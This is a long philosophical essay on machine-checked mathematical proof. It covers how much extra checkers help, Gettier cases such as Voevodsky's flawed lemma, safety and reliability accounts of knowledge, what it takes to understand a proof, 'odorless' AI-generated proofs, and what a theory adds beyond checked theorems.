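The number theorist Andrew Granville thinks the community is still the best safeguard. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact*, he says mathematicians accept a proof because many people have examined it from different perspectives. He wasn't sure Lean was any more secure, since its results are only as good as the people who translate proofs into its language. This is a fair worry about theorem statements, but much less convincing about the steps of a proof, because the kernel will normally reject a badly translated step, while a tired referee may miss a mistake.

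In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) also asks whether anyone can prove that an automated prover's claims are correct. Con-leche's correctness proof is a partial answer, but it doesn't cover the hardware that runs con-leche, and any checker leaves some chance of error.

### How much do extra checkers help?

In 1739 David Hume wrote of a mathematician that "Every time he runs over his proofs, his confidence increases", and that it increases still more when his friends approve. How much repeated checks should increase confidence depends on whether they can all fail for the same reason. De Toffoli calls it "far-fetched" to assume that different mathematicians' checks are independent, and says that who checked a proof matters as well as how many people did.

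Suppose that k checkers examine an invalid proof. With probability c, something goes wrong that affects them all, and they all accept it. Otherwise they make mistakes independently, with probabilities e₁, e₂, …, eₖ. The probability that all of them accept the invalid proof is

c + (1 − c) × e₁ × e₂ × … × eₖ.

Take some purely illustrative numbers. Let each checker wrongly accept one invalid proof in 100 when there is no shared failure, and let a shared failure occur once in 10,000 times. Out of a million invalid proofs, the checkers would all accept about this many:

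| Checkers | Through independent mistakes | Through a shared failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 100 | 10,099 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 100 | 100 |

The second checker removes about 98% of the errors that would otherwise get through. The fourth, fifth and sixth together remove only about 1% of the errors left after the third, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the failure that all the checkers share. To reduce the risk further, people have to make the checks less alike.

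Several Lean kernels could fail together because of a flaw in the underlying theory, a mistake in the exported file they all read, or code that one developer copied from another's kernel. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, so it helped that Rubinstein published scripts that work without it.

Human referees have shared failures too. Twelve referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. If each had independently had a 30% chance of missing an error (another illustrative figure), the chance that all twelve missed it would have been about one in two million. Yet De Toffoli reports that they were only 99% sure the proof was correct. The proof relied on computer calculations that none of them could check by hand, and adding more referees wouldn't have helped with that.

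The table gives the chance that an invalid proof will pass. The chance that an accepted proof is invalid also depends on how many of the submitted proofs are invalid. Suppose that three checkers receive a million proofs and always accept the valid ones. If half are invalid, about 50 of these pass along with 500,000 valid ones, so roughly one accepted proof in 10,000 is invalid. If 99% are invalid, about 100 of them pass along with only 10,000 valid ones, so roughly one accepted proof in 100 is invalid. The proportion would be higher still if people searched for bugs and submitted proofs designed to exploit them.

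All of this concerns whether the formal statement follows from the axioms. The statement might also not be the theorem people had in mind. If that happens once in 1,000 times, and the proof is invalid once in 10,000 times (the lower figure), the chance of at least one of these errors is at most 11 in 10,000, and wrong statements account for ten of the 11. Running more kernels doesn't reduce the risk of a wrong statement. For the classification of finite simple groups, one careful reader of the definitions would probably increase mathematicians' confidence more than another kernel would.

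## Can a checked theorem be true and justified and still not be known?

A faulty check can still lead to a true belief. A kernel might accept an invalid proof of a statement that happens to be true, or the formal statement might misstate the intended theorem, which is true anyway. People who relied on the check would believe a true theorem for what looked like a good reason. Most philosophers would say they didn't know it, because they were right only by luck.

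### Gettier's objection

The standard example comes from the philosopher Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too, though he has never counted them. His conclusion is true and he has good reason to believe it, but he doesn't know it.

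Philosophers call this a Gettier case. The argument assumes that people can have good reason to believe something false, as Smith did about Jones, but that assumption looks wrong in mathematics. If only a proof counts as a good reason, and a proof leads from true axioms by steps that preserve truth, then nobody can have good reason to believe a false theorem. In 1967 the philosopher Alvin Goldman limited his theory of knowledge to empirical matters because he thought the traditional analysis was "adequate for knowledge of nonempirical truths".

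The usual recipe for building Gettier cases doesn't work in mathematics. It starts with a justified false belief and changes the situation to make the belief true by luck, for example by giving Smith the job he expected Jones to get. No change of situation can make a false mathematical statement true. *Mathematical Gettier Cases and Their Implications* (Barton 2021) instead uses cases in which the theorem is true all along and the fault is in the reasons for believing it.

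### Voevodsky's lemma

One of these cases is real. In 1992–93 Vladimir Voevodsky wrote "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers", a paper that supported a new approach to motivic cohomology, which uses algebra to study shapes given by polynomial equations. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky gave a series of lectures in Princeton, and the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. It was only then that Voevodsky discovered a mistake in the proof of a key lemma. The lemma could not be saved as stated, but he proved a weaker, more complicated one that was enough for all the applications. The corrected argument came out in 2006.

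From 1993 to 1999, the main results were true and experts relied on them, but the published proof was wrong. Barton concludes that Voevodsky and his readers had justified true beliefs without knowledge. They were lucky that a weaker lemma was enough to prove the results.

Because the results were true, the mistake was also harder to find. A false theorem tends to contradict other theorems sooner or later. Barton mentions a 1999 result in set theory that contradicted an established theorem, so people knew its proof must contain an error. Voevodsky's results contradicted nothing, so somebody had to come across the faulty step itself. Voevodsky (2014) writes in *Univalent Foundations* that a technical argument that is hard to check, comes from a trusted author and looks like arguments known to be correct "is hardly ever checked in detail". The episode frightened him, and according to Quanta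 Magazine (2015), he began to worry that he would never be completely confident in his work unless he formalised it on a computer.

Mathematicians who only cited the results had even less chance of noticing. Barton says that people use a theorem as a "black box" when they rely on it without being able to defend its proof. Everyone who uses the classification of finite simple groups does this, because no single person knows the whole proof. People who used Voevodsky's results in this way may have made no mistake, but their theorems still depended on his luck.

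### Did the flawed proof justify anything?

Barton attributes this to mathematicians working with a fallible kind of justification, an idea he takes from De Toffoli. She calls an argument a "simil-proof" if qualified people accept it as a proof and it meets their community's standards, whether or not it contains a serious error. Voevodsky's readers had a simil-proof, so they were justified in believing his result. De Toffoli argues that the main purpose of this kind of justification is to ensure that mathematicians can correct their inevitable errors. Voevodsky's argument did allow its error to be corrected, though this took six years.

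Others reply that a flawed proof never justified anything. In a revised version of the paper, Barton (2023) connects this view with Kurt Gödel's description of a proof as "a sequence of thoughts convincing a sound mind", and with Hannes Leitgeb's requirement that each step make evident why it preserves truth. A step that doesn't preserve truth can't meet that requirement. On this view, Voevodsky's readers only thought they had a justification, and Goldman was right about mathematics after all.

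The revised paper treats both conceptions as legitimate. On either one, nobody knew the results on the strength of the original proof, but the two differ on which requirement for knowledge was missing. The fallible conception is more useful to someone deciding what to believe. In 1995 one mathematician might have read Voevodsky's paper carefully while another read a correct paper just as carefully. On the stricter conception only the second was justified, but neither could have told which of them was. Someone who sees Lean's check mark beside a theorem likewise cannot tell whether they are justified in the stricter sense.

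### Three cases for machine checking

A kernel would have rejected the proof of Voevodsky's lemma, but luck can get in elsewhere.

Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true, and an AI system submits a proof of it that Lean accepts only because of a bug. A user who believes the conjecture because Lean accepted the proof doesn't know that it is true, because the same bug could have let through a proof that it is false. A real bug let through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. Barton describes a similar case, in which a computer's malfunctions happen to cancel out.

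In the second case there is no bug. Suppose that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and that a user tries to prove this in Lean. Their formal statement is that for every n there are primes p and q, both greater than n, that differ by at most 2. They have forgotten to require that p and q are different. Since p and q can be the same prime, the statement means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. The kernel rightly accepts the proof, and the intended statement is also true. The user knows that the formal statement is true, but is right about the pairs of primes only by luck.

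Loeffler's first Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis was equivalent to the real hypothesis only by luck, so it could have led to a milder case of a theorem that is true and justified but not known.

In the third case, the check and the statement are both sound, but the believer has only read about them. On 22 November 2026, someone reads in a careful newspaper that several programs have accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They have never seen the code and may not know what a kernel is. It seems right to say they know the hypothesis is true, much as people know election results without counting the votes. They have what Barton calls justification of a mathematical proposition, but not mathematical justification, which requires working through an argument.

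This verdict depends on the newspaper. In another of Barton's examples, a mathematician who has no idea whether Goldbach's conjecture is true tells a friend, as a prank, that it is. If the conjecture is true, the friend has a justified true belief but not knowledge. Readers would be in the same position if a usually careful website reported a successful check of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had run one.

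### Requiring true grounds

Smith lacked knowledge because he relied on the false belief that Jones would get the job. One remedy is to say that a person knows something only if none of their grounds for believing it are false. This rules out knowledge in the first two machine cases, since in one the proof contains an invalid step and in the other the user falsely believes that the formal statement is about pairs of different primes.

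The condition is too strict for informal proofs if it covers every slip. De Toffoli thinks that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem most likely contains minor errors, but she still counts it as a proof because it is "essentially correct", meaning that it has no errors that would invalidate the conclusion or be too hard to fix. It isn't obvious where to draw that line. Voevodsky, for example, repaired his argument but needed a different lemma to do it.

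The condition can also be too lenient. A mathematician who used one of Voevodsky's true results without reading its proof might have reasoned entirely from true statements. To explain why they lacked knowledge, we have to count that unread proof among their grounds. The same problem arises for users of Lean. Their grounds might be every step of the formal proof, or only the fact that Lean accepted it, which is true even when the kernel has a bug.

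### Requiring a reliable method

Goldman later proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Reliability depends on how often the process leads to true beliefs, so this avoids the question of what the user's grounds include. But a user in the first case can be described as trusting Lean, which is very reliable, or as trusting Lean with a proof that exploits a particular bug, which is not.

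Reliability also fails to explain why mathematicians insist on proof when methods like the Miller–Rabin test can be more reliable. Hamami's *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (2020) calls this challenge the "reliability argument". A low error rate may not guarantee knowledge either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* reports Duncan Pritchard's argument that a woman whose lottery ticket has a tiny chance of winning doesn't know that it has lost, even after the draw, if she has only thought about the odds. On his account, she does know once she reads the result in a newspaper, although a misprint is more likely than a win.

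### Safety for truths that could not have been false

Pritchard's explanation is that the woman could easily have been wrong when she relied on the odds, because only a few balls had to fall differently, whereas the newspaper would have misled her only if several editors had missed a mistake. A belief that could not easily have been false is "safe", and Pritchard, Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa have all defended safety as a condition for knowledge. According to the encyclopedia, the lottery argument is open to doubt because a small technical fault could also cause a misprint.

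Mathematics creates a larger problem for safety. In a case from *Global Safety*, Paige uses a calculator to multiply 12 by 13 and gets 156. Unknown to her, the calculator is broken and produces answers at random. She doesn't know that 12 × 13 = 156, but her belief could not have been false, because 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible situation. If safety depends only on whether that one belief could have been false, the belief is safe however she formed it. Any belief in a true theorem would then be safe too, even a lucky guess.

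The usual fix is to apply the condition to the method, so that a belief is safe if the person could not easily have reached a false belief, on this or a related question, by using the same method in similar circumstances. Paige's belief is then unsafe because her method could easily have led her to a false belief, such as 12 × 13 = 146.

For machine checking, the conditions then give these results:

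| Case | Is everything in the grounds true? | Is the method reliable? | Is the method safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kernel bug lets through an invalid proof of a true statement | No, a step is invalid | Usually, but not for proofs that exploit the bug | No, a false statement could have passed the same way |
| The formal statement is wrong but the intended one is true | No, the user misreads the statement | Only if somebody checks statements carefully | No, the same oversight could have hidden a false conjecture |
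| The check is sound and the reader knows only a news report | Yes, if the report is accurate | Yes, for a careful newspaper | Yes, if the newspaper would not have printed an unconfirmed claim |

These results depend on how we describe the method. In another case from *Global Safety*, Tom takes his temperature with a thermometer picked at random from a box. It gives the right reading, but it is the only one in the box that works. His belief is safe if we describe his method as using that particular thermometer, but unsafe if we describe it as using a thermometer from the box. The second answer seems better.

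A similar question arises about people who used Lean before the bug fix of July 2026. Their kernel could accept a contradiction, but most of them checked valid proofs that had nothing to do with the bug. It would be strange to say that they knew none of their theorems. People who write honest proofs seldom trigger a kernel bug by accident, so they could not easily have ended up with a false theorem in this way. An AI system that tries millions of variations until one passes is more likely to find a bug, so someone who relies on the same kernel to check that system's output may have a less safe method, even if the particular proof is valid.

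*Global Safety* proposes considering only methods that are reliable in general, and asking whether the person could easily have reached a false belief in the inquiry they were pursuing. But *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that Pritchard's version of this kind of repair still has trouble with truths that could not have been false, even if it also requires the believer to use an ability.

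Whether people knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true doesn't depend on this dispute. By 21 November, people who followed the checks had a safe method of forming their belief, because at least one of the kernels would very probably have rejected an invalid proof. Someone who believed Alpöge's announcement the day before, without waiting for any check, would have had the same true belief by a much less safe method.

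### Who knows the theorem?

So far the knower has been a single user, but no single user did everything that made belief in the Riemann hypothesis safe. Number theorists vetted the statement, programmers wrote the kernels, and Sutherland and others ran them. Each had to trust what the others reported for part of the case. Barton leaves open whether the real knower in mathematics is the community rather than any individual.

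A community can also be right by luck. Barton reports that a paper in topos theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, was rejected because experts regarded its result as "folklore", meaning they all knew it though nobody had published a proof. When one of them, André Joyal, tried to write down the proof he thought he had, it took him a night of work, and the argument depended only partly on the theory he had expected to use. The theorem the experts had agreed on was true, but its standard proof turned out to be flawed.

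The philosopher Karl Popper thought that scientific knowledge needs no knower. De Toffoli, in *The Epistemological Subject(s) of Mathematics*, quotes his phrase "knowledge without a knower", which covers the theories and problems people have created, including consequences nobody will ever discover. In this sense, the Lean archive contained mathematical knowledge before anyone had checked it. But people wanted to know whether they could rely on the theorem, and the archive was little help until somebody ran a kernel on it.

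For the Riemann hypothesis, the most natural answer is that both the community and many individuals knew it was true. It is harder to say who had a proof in De Toffoli's sense, because that requires being able to respond when someone challenges a step. Barton points out that a person doesn't have a proof of the Poincaré conjecture just because they carry a copy of one. A Lean user could do slightly better by showing which rule any disputed step follows, but they usually couldn't say what the step was for.

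Barton distinguishes how well an argument fits the mathematical facts from how well the person who has it understands how its parts depend on each other. The two can vary independently. In 1995 Voevodsky understood motivic cohomology extremely well, but a key lemma in his argument was wrong. A pupil who has memorised the quadratic formula may get every answer right without knowing why it works. The formula is true and the method is reliable and safe, so the pupil knows the answers. Most people who knew the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November were in the pupil's position. They could have named the programs that accepted the proof, but they could not have given a mathematical reason why ζ has no zero with real part 0.6.

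## What does it take to understand a proof?

A pupil who has only memorised the quadratic formula doesn't understand it, but it is harder to say what the pupil lacks. Philosophers have given several accounts of what it takes to understand a proof. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to test them on.

Given any finite list of primes, let N be their product plus 1. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them is a factor of N. But every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor, so N has one that isn't on the list. Therefore no finite list contains all the primes. For example, the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 gives N = 30,031, which equals 59 × 509, and neither of those primes is on the list.

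A reader can check every step in a minute and still wonder why anybody would think of multiplying the primes and adding 1.

### Reconstructing the plan

Hamami and Morris, in *Understanding in Mathematics*, propose that people understand a proof when they have rationally reconstructed the plan behind it. A plan starts with the intention to prove the theorem. The author turns this into smaller goals, and those into smaller ones still, until each is a single inference. Readers have to work out which steps serve which goals, and then reproduce for themselves the reasoning that led from each goal to the steps below it. A plan for Euclid's proof might look like this:

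| Goal or step | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|
| 1. Show that every finite list of primes leaves one out | Nobody can write down infinitely many primes, but a single argument can deal with every finite list |
| 1.1. Find a number N greater than 1 that no prime on the list divides | It is hard to produce a new prime directly, but any prime factor of N will be one |
| 1.1.1. Multiply the primes on the list together | This gives a number that all of them divide |
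| 1.1.2. Add 1 | A prime that divides two numbers also divides their difference, so no prime divides two neighbouring numbers |
| 1.2. Infer that a prime factor of N is missing from the list | No prime on the list divides N |
| 2. Infer that there are infinitely many primes | If there were finitely many, somebody could list them all |

The multiplication comes first in the written proof, but the planner reaches it only after settling two larger goals. Hamami and Morris compare this to a plane trip, where taking the bus to the airport is one of the first steps but one of the last that people plan. Someone who only wants to verify the proof can follow the steps in their written order and ignore the plan.

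On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and we can identify exactly what a reader has not understood. For example, a reader who follows everything except the reason for adding 1 has understood all but one row of the table.

Hamami and Morris try their account on a proof, published by James McKay in 1959, that is much easier to check than to understand. The theorem is about groups, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. It implies that the number of rotations that bring the cube back to its starting position when repeated three times is a multiple of 3. McKay considers every list of three rotations that bring the cube back when done in order. There are 24 × 24 = 576 such lists, because the first two rotations can be anything and they determine the third. Moving the first rotation to the end of a list gives another list of the same kind, so the lists come in sets of three, except those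 whose three rotations are all the same. Since 576 is a multiple of 3, the number of exceptions, which is nine, must be one too.

Readers can confirm all this without seeing why McKay thought of counting lists. Hamami and Morris find the reason in his introduction, which deals with the case of two. Rotations that don't undo themselves come in pairs, each undoing the other. Since 24 is even, the number of rotations left over, which do undo themselves, must also be even, and it is ten. Lists of three are the natural extension of those pairs. This supports the account, since what removes the puzzlement is the reason for a step in the plan. But Hamami and Morris chose the example themselves and didn't test it on readers.

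### Understanding as a set of abilities

Avigad starts from what people can do. In a 2008 paper that Hamami and Morris quote, he listed eleven abilities that people may have in mind when they say that someone understands a proof. Here are four of them, turned into questions about Euclid's:

| Ability | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a gap | Why does every whole number greater than 1 have a prime factor? | Its smallest factor greater than 1 must be prime, because any factor of that factor would also be a factor of the number |
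| Seeing where the proof uses an assumption | Where does it matter that the list is finite? | In the multiplication, because an infinite list of primes has no product |
| Calculating something the theorem promises | Given 2, 3 and 5, how far might we have to search for another prime? | No further than 31, which is 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 |
| Adapting the argument | Do infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4? | Yes, by a variation on the same proof |

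Given a list of primes that leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4, we can find another one. For 3, 7 and 11, multiplying their product by 4 and subtracting 1 gives 923. None of the three divides 923, which also leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4. Since 923 is odd, each of its prime factors leaves a remainder of 1 or 3. Numbers that leave 1 have a product that leaves 1, as in 5 × 13 = 65, so at least one prime factor of 923 must leave 3. The factors are 13 and 71, and 71 is the new prime.

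The same trick fails for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Starting from a list containing only 5, it gives 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, but 21 is 3 × 7, and both factors leave a remainder of 3. Someone who understands the argument can explain that the trick fails because two numbers that leave 3 can have a product that leaves 1, while someone who has only memorised the proof may not notice the failure.

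Hamami and Morris think the two accounts are compatible, because theirs describes how people come to understand a proof and Avigad's describes the state they end up in. They say their account explains five of the eleven abilities, and they attribute the others to verification or to general mathematical skill. They attribute the ability to generalise a theorem to verification, but the example above suggests that it depends on understanding the proof's plan. To see that subtracting 1 works as well as adding it, a reader has to know that the 1 was added to produce a number that no prime on the list divides.

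A difficulty for the ability account is that no list of abilities is complete, and what counts as enough depends on the context. A teacher might say that a student understands Euclid's proof even if a number theorist would want to see much more before agreeing. Avigad accepts this and says that talk of understanding a concept is vague and open-ended in the same way. He says philosophers can make such talk more precise by saying which abilities they mean.

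### Do some proofs explain more than others?

Some philosophers think that understanding depends on the proof as well as the reader. In 1978 Mark Steiner distinguished proofs that explain why a theorem holds from proofs that show only that it does. *Explanation* (2023) gives an example of each. The explanatory proof shows that the perpendicular bisectors of a triangle's sides, the lines that cross each side at its midpoint and at a right angle, all meet at one point. Every point on a bisector is equally far from the two corners at the ends of that side. The point where two bisectors meet is therefore equally far from all three corners, so the third bisector passes through it too. The other example is the computer's part of the four-colour proof, which checks one case after another and doesn't seem to explain why they all pass.

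Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof visibly depends on a characteristic property of its subject matter, so readers can see how the result would change if the property did. Euclid's proof does well on this test. In the number system that contains every fraction with an odd denominator, 3 has a reciprocal, 1/3. It therefore divides everything, as 1 does among the whole numbers, and doesn't count as a prime. The same is true of every other odd number, which leaves 2 as essentially the only prime. Euclid's argument fails at the step that requires N to have a prime factor, because 2 + 1 = 3 has none in this system. The infinity of primes therefore depends on N always having one.

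Even so, some readers may prefer a proof based on Leonhard Euler's product formula, which links the primes to the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. If 2, 3 and 5 were the only primes, the sum could never exceed 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 = 3.75, but it passes that figure at the 24th term. Any other finite list of primes would also limit the sum, which in fact grows without limit. Unlike Euclid's proof, which produces a missing prime, this one gives information about how common primes are. If the primes were as rare as the square numbers 4, 9, 16 and so on, the product would never exceed 2, so primes must be more common than that. It isn't obvious that either proof gives *the* reason why there are infinitely many primes.

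Mathematicians do look for reasons of this kind. *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice* (2025) reports using Google's Gemini to search mathematical papers for passages about why results hold. One passage describes how mathematicians studied the way terms cancel in simple cases to find out why a formula always produces a polynomial. But Gemini also flagged passages that merely called something "nice" or "instructive", so the search needed a strict second filter.

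Tanswell and Berg point out in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that many traditional proofs may also fail to explain their theorems, so a lack of explanation, if it is a fault, isn't unique to computer proofs. Avigad notes that mathematicians also judge proofs by their simplicity, generality and depth. A proof can be valuable in one of these ways even if philosophers can't agree on whether it explains anything.

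### What people wanted from the four-colour proof

Thurston remarked in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the four-colour controversy was mainly about understanding. The essay is about what mathematicians accomplish, which he thought was finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics. He thought computers made this easier to see. Beginners, he wrote, might print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they had no use for the list.

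Some evidence supports his reading of the controversy. *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes Paul Erdős, who wrote in 1991 that he would be much happier with a proof that didn't need a computer but would accept Appel and Haken's, since "beggars cannot be choosers". *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) reports that people are still looking for a proof that explains why four colours are enough. The theorem had had a formal proof for about twenty years by then, so doubt about the theorem is unlikely to be their reason.

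In the early years, though, rumours of errors in the proof made it harder to separate doubt from the wish to understand. Thurston was also giving his own interpretation rather than reporting a survey. *As Thurston Says* examines how often other writers have relied on his essay, and contrasts it with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers and describe mathematical practice very differently.

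In his account of how people understand mathematics, Thurston lists seven ways to think of a derivative, which measures how fast a quantity changes. They include the slope of a curve, a speed, and what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. He remembered learning each as a new idea and having to reconcile it with the others. He warned that when mathematicians translate these ideas into formal definitions, the differences between them "start to evaporate" unless somebody makes a great effort to preserve them.

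### What a formal proof leaves out

In Mathlib's version of Euclid's theorem, for any number n there is a prime at least as large as n. The proof multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to n, adds 1 and takes the sum's smallest factor greater than 1. If n is 5, the sum is 121 and the factor is 11.

When Lean's kernel checks Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, the term it checks contains every logical dependency. It includes the lemma showing that the factor is prime, the lemmas showing that it isn't too small, and what each lemma applies to. It doesn't include the reason for starting with that product or for adding 1. With small adjustments, the kernel would also accept a proof that multiplied the product by 1,000 before adding 1, although the 1,000 has no purpose.

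A proof written with tactics preserves more of the plan. Hamami and Morris note that tactics are closely related to the planning they describe, since both can replace a goal with smaller ones. If the author also states the intermediate results, a reader can recover much of the tree of goals from the file. The reader still has to find the reasons for the choices in comments or work them out, and the original Riemann archive had no comments.

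Formal proofs may not convey the same understanding as informal ones, but they help with some of the abilities in Avigad's account. For example, a user can delete an assumption and see which steps, if any, fail. Euclid's argument doesn't need the assumption that the numbers on the list are prime. The same steps show that no finite list of positive whole numbers contains every prime, which is easy to overlook because the list is usually introduced as a list of primes.

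Avigad also stresses modularity, the division of a long argument into parts that people can understand separately. He compares this to assembling a machine in sections so that the worktable never gets too crowded. A proof assistant makes the division strict, because anyone using a lemma needs only its statement, not its proof. Avigad cites an essay by Heather Macbeth on the new forms of abstraction that proof assistants support. Someone reading a well-organised formal proof might therefore understand how its parts fit together better than someone reading a journal article, but know less about why anyone chose those parts.

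### Odorless proofs

According to Klowden and Tao, experienced mathematicians often judge an argument by its "smell" before they check its steps. A good sign is an explanation of which parts matter most, which are new and which are routine. This also helps readers judge how robust the proof is. If they know the strategy, they can often repair a misplaced sign that might otherwise leave them with no usable argument.

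Klowden and Tao worry that an AI system trained only to produce formally correct proofs could write "odorless" ones, which would look like good human proofs and pass every check but offer much less insight than expected. They mention the solutions that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof gave to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which were formally correct but contained redundant or inexplicable steps. An odorless version of Euclid's proof might include the useless factor of 1,000 and then show at length that it does no harm.

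In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions, and about 30 experts refereed the 39 answers. For seven of the problems, at least one system's answer passed with no more than minor revisions. The referees repeatedly complained that the systems explained routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the most difficult ones, sometimes with the phrase "standard arguments". In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, Boldt (2026) suggests that this happens because routine steps occur often in the training data and new ones don't. This is a plausible guess, though human authors skip hard steps too.

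A kernel would have rejected any proof with a real gap at the hard step, but readers would not have learned from its check which step was hard. The organisers scored exposition separately from correctness in their third batch, in October 2026. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the academic system ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on four of its submissions. These tests had ten problems each and different scoring rules, so they don't show how fast the systems' explanations are improving.

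*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compared the style of correct proofs on 382 problems from school-level competitions. Most of its measures of quality were only weakly related to how many problems a model solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times longer than necessary. But other AI models did most of the judging, and nobody tested whether people who read the proofs understood them. A short proof also isn't always easier to follow, as McKay's shows.

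People have sometimes supplied the explanation afterwards. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős's about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians explained the proof in an accompanying article. In July Alpöge posted a short AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, without any explanation, and Tao published what he called a "digestion" of it the next day. Both arguments were far shorter than the Riemann proof, so an expert could study each in full.

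### Could an AI understand a proof?

On Avigad's account, an AI could understand a proof. He says the abilities that make up understanding can belong to students, communities or neural networks, and that a theory of understanding can leave open how each of them works. An AI that can fill the gaps in Euclid's proof and adapt it to primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 has some of the understanding that a good student has. It may have some abilities without others. For example, Claude suggested the chain of theta lifts that made the Riemann proof possible, but the prose version it drafted with Alpöge was unreadable.

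Hamami and Morris's account is harder to apply because it requires readers to reproduce each choice in the proof through their own practical reasoning. An AI could do this if it only means giving the right reasons for the choices. If it means having intentions, whether an AI could do it depends on what an intention is, which a test about primes won't settle.

They suggest that people can understand a proof written by an AI by reading it as if a rational planner had written it. They try this on a short induction proof by an early system called NaturalProver and find it possible to understand. But two lines of the calculation merely repeat the expression above them, so a reader won't find a purpose for those lines. The method works where a sensible plan fits the steps, whether or not the AI had one. An odorless proof may contain many steps that fit no sensible plan.

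Tanswell and Berg are more sceptical about language models. They argue that however reliable a model becomes, nobody can be confident that it has settled on the same concepts as mathematicians, because it could give any number of correct answers and still have a concept that differs in some untested case. This is a reason for caution, but a teacher also sees only finitely many of a pupil's answers. Teachers do, however, have long experience of how pupils go wrong, and there is less experience of how AI systems do.

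An AI's understanding wouldn't automatically help anyone else. Thurston called the transfer of understanding from one person to another "hard and tricky", even between mathematicians who share a language. For other people, whether a proof is explanatory matters more than whether its author understood it. If an AI wrote down the argument about perpendicular bisectors, people would learn why the lines meet even if the AI understood nothing.

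Klowden and Tao suggest that the ability to explain and defend a proof is still a workable test of understanding, though they ask whether people would just raise the standard once AI systems passed it. Avigad's account is the easiest to turn into a test, and Hamami and Morris's can be tested by asking for the reason behind each choice. While philosophers disagree about what makes a proof explanatory, there is no comparable test for that. Both kinds of test need new questions, because Euclid's proof and the usual remarks about it appear in many textbooks, and a student or an AI may answer correctly from memory alone.

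The Riemann proof is new enough to provide such questions. One is whether the 9 matters in the ceiling x^(½ + 9ε). A reader who has followed the outline of the proof can work out that it doesn't, because the bound holds for every small positive ε, so 9ε can be made arbitrarily small. A much harder question, still open in early December 2026, is why a chain of theta lifts should produce any ceiling at all.

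## What does a theory provide that a collection of checked theorems does not?

Someone who understands a proof can often adapt it to a similar problem. A theory may make this unnecessary by providing one general argument that covers both problems and explains why their answers agree or differ. Square roots are a small example.

### From √2 to every square root

A number is irrational if it doesn't equal any fraction of two whole numbers. The usual proof that √2 is irrational starts by supposing that √2 = a/b, a fraction in lowest terms. Squaring gives a² = 2b², so a² is even. Odd numbers have odd squares, so a must be even, say a = 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is even too. But a and b can't both be even if the fraction is in lowest terms, so there is no such fraction.

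Lean can check the standard proof that √2 is irrational, but the checked theorem gives no information about √3. To adapt the proof, somebody has to replace "even" with "divisible by 3" and show that if 3 divides a², it also divides a. The same argument works for 5, 6 and 7. It fails for 4, as it should, because √4 is 2. But it also fails for 8, because 8 divides 4² without dividing 4, and yet √8 is irrational. A user with checked proofs for 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 still couldn't explain from them why √4 is rational and √8 is not.

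Unique factorisation covers every case at once. Each whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order. For example, 360 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 5, with three 2s, two 3s and one 5. Squaring a number doubles the count of each prime, so every count in a square is even.

If √n = a/b for whole numbers a and b, then a² = n × b². Every prime occurs an even number of times in a² and in b², so it must also occur an even number of times in n. Halving these counts gives the prime factors of a whole number whose square is n. Therefore √n is either a whole number or irrational. For example, √4 is a whole number because 4 contains two 2s, while √8 is irrational because 8 contains three.

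### What people can do with the theory

Mathlib includes this general theorem, so a formal library can contain more than isolated facts. But people get more from the theory than a longer list of irrational numbers.

A theory gives mathematicians concepts they can use on other questions, such as the number of times a prime occurs in a number's factorization. A positive whole number has a whole-number square root if every prime's count is a multiple of 2, and the same test works for cube roots with 3 in place of 2. In the 1890s Kurt Hensel used this count to define a distance in which two numbers are close if a chosen prime divides their difference many times. Number theorists still use the number systems he built from it.

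They can also predict where a result might fail. The Gaussian integers in which the multiple of i is even, such as 3 + 2i, form a system of their own, since adding or multiplying two of them gives another. Factorisation in this system isn't unique, because 4 is both 2 × 2 and 2i × (−2i), and none of these factors splits further. The rule about square roots fails too, because the square root of −1 is i, which isn't in the system but equals 2i/2, a fraction of two numbers that are. Somebody who knew only that the theorem holds for whole numbers would have had no reason to look for a counterexample here.

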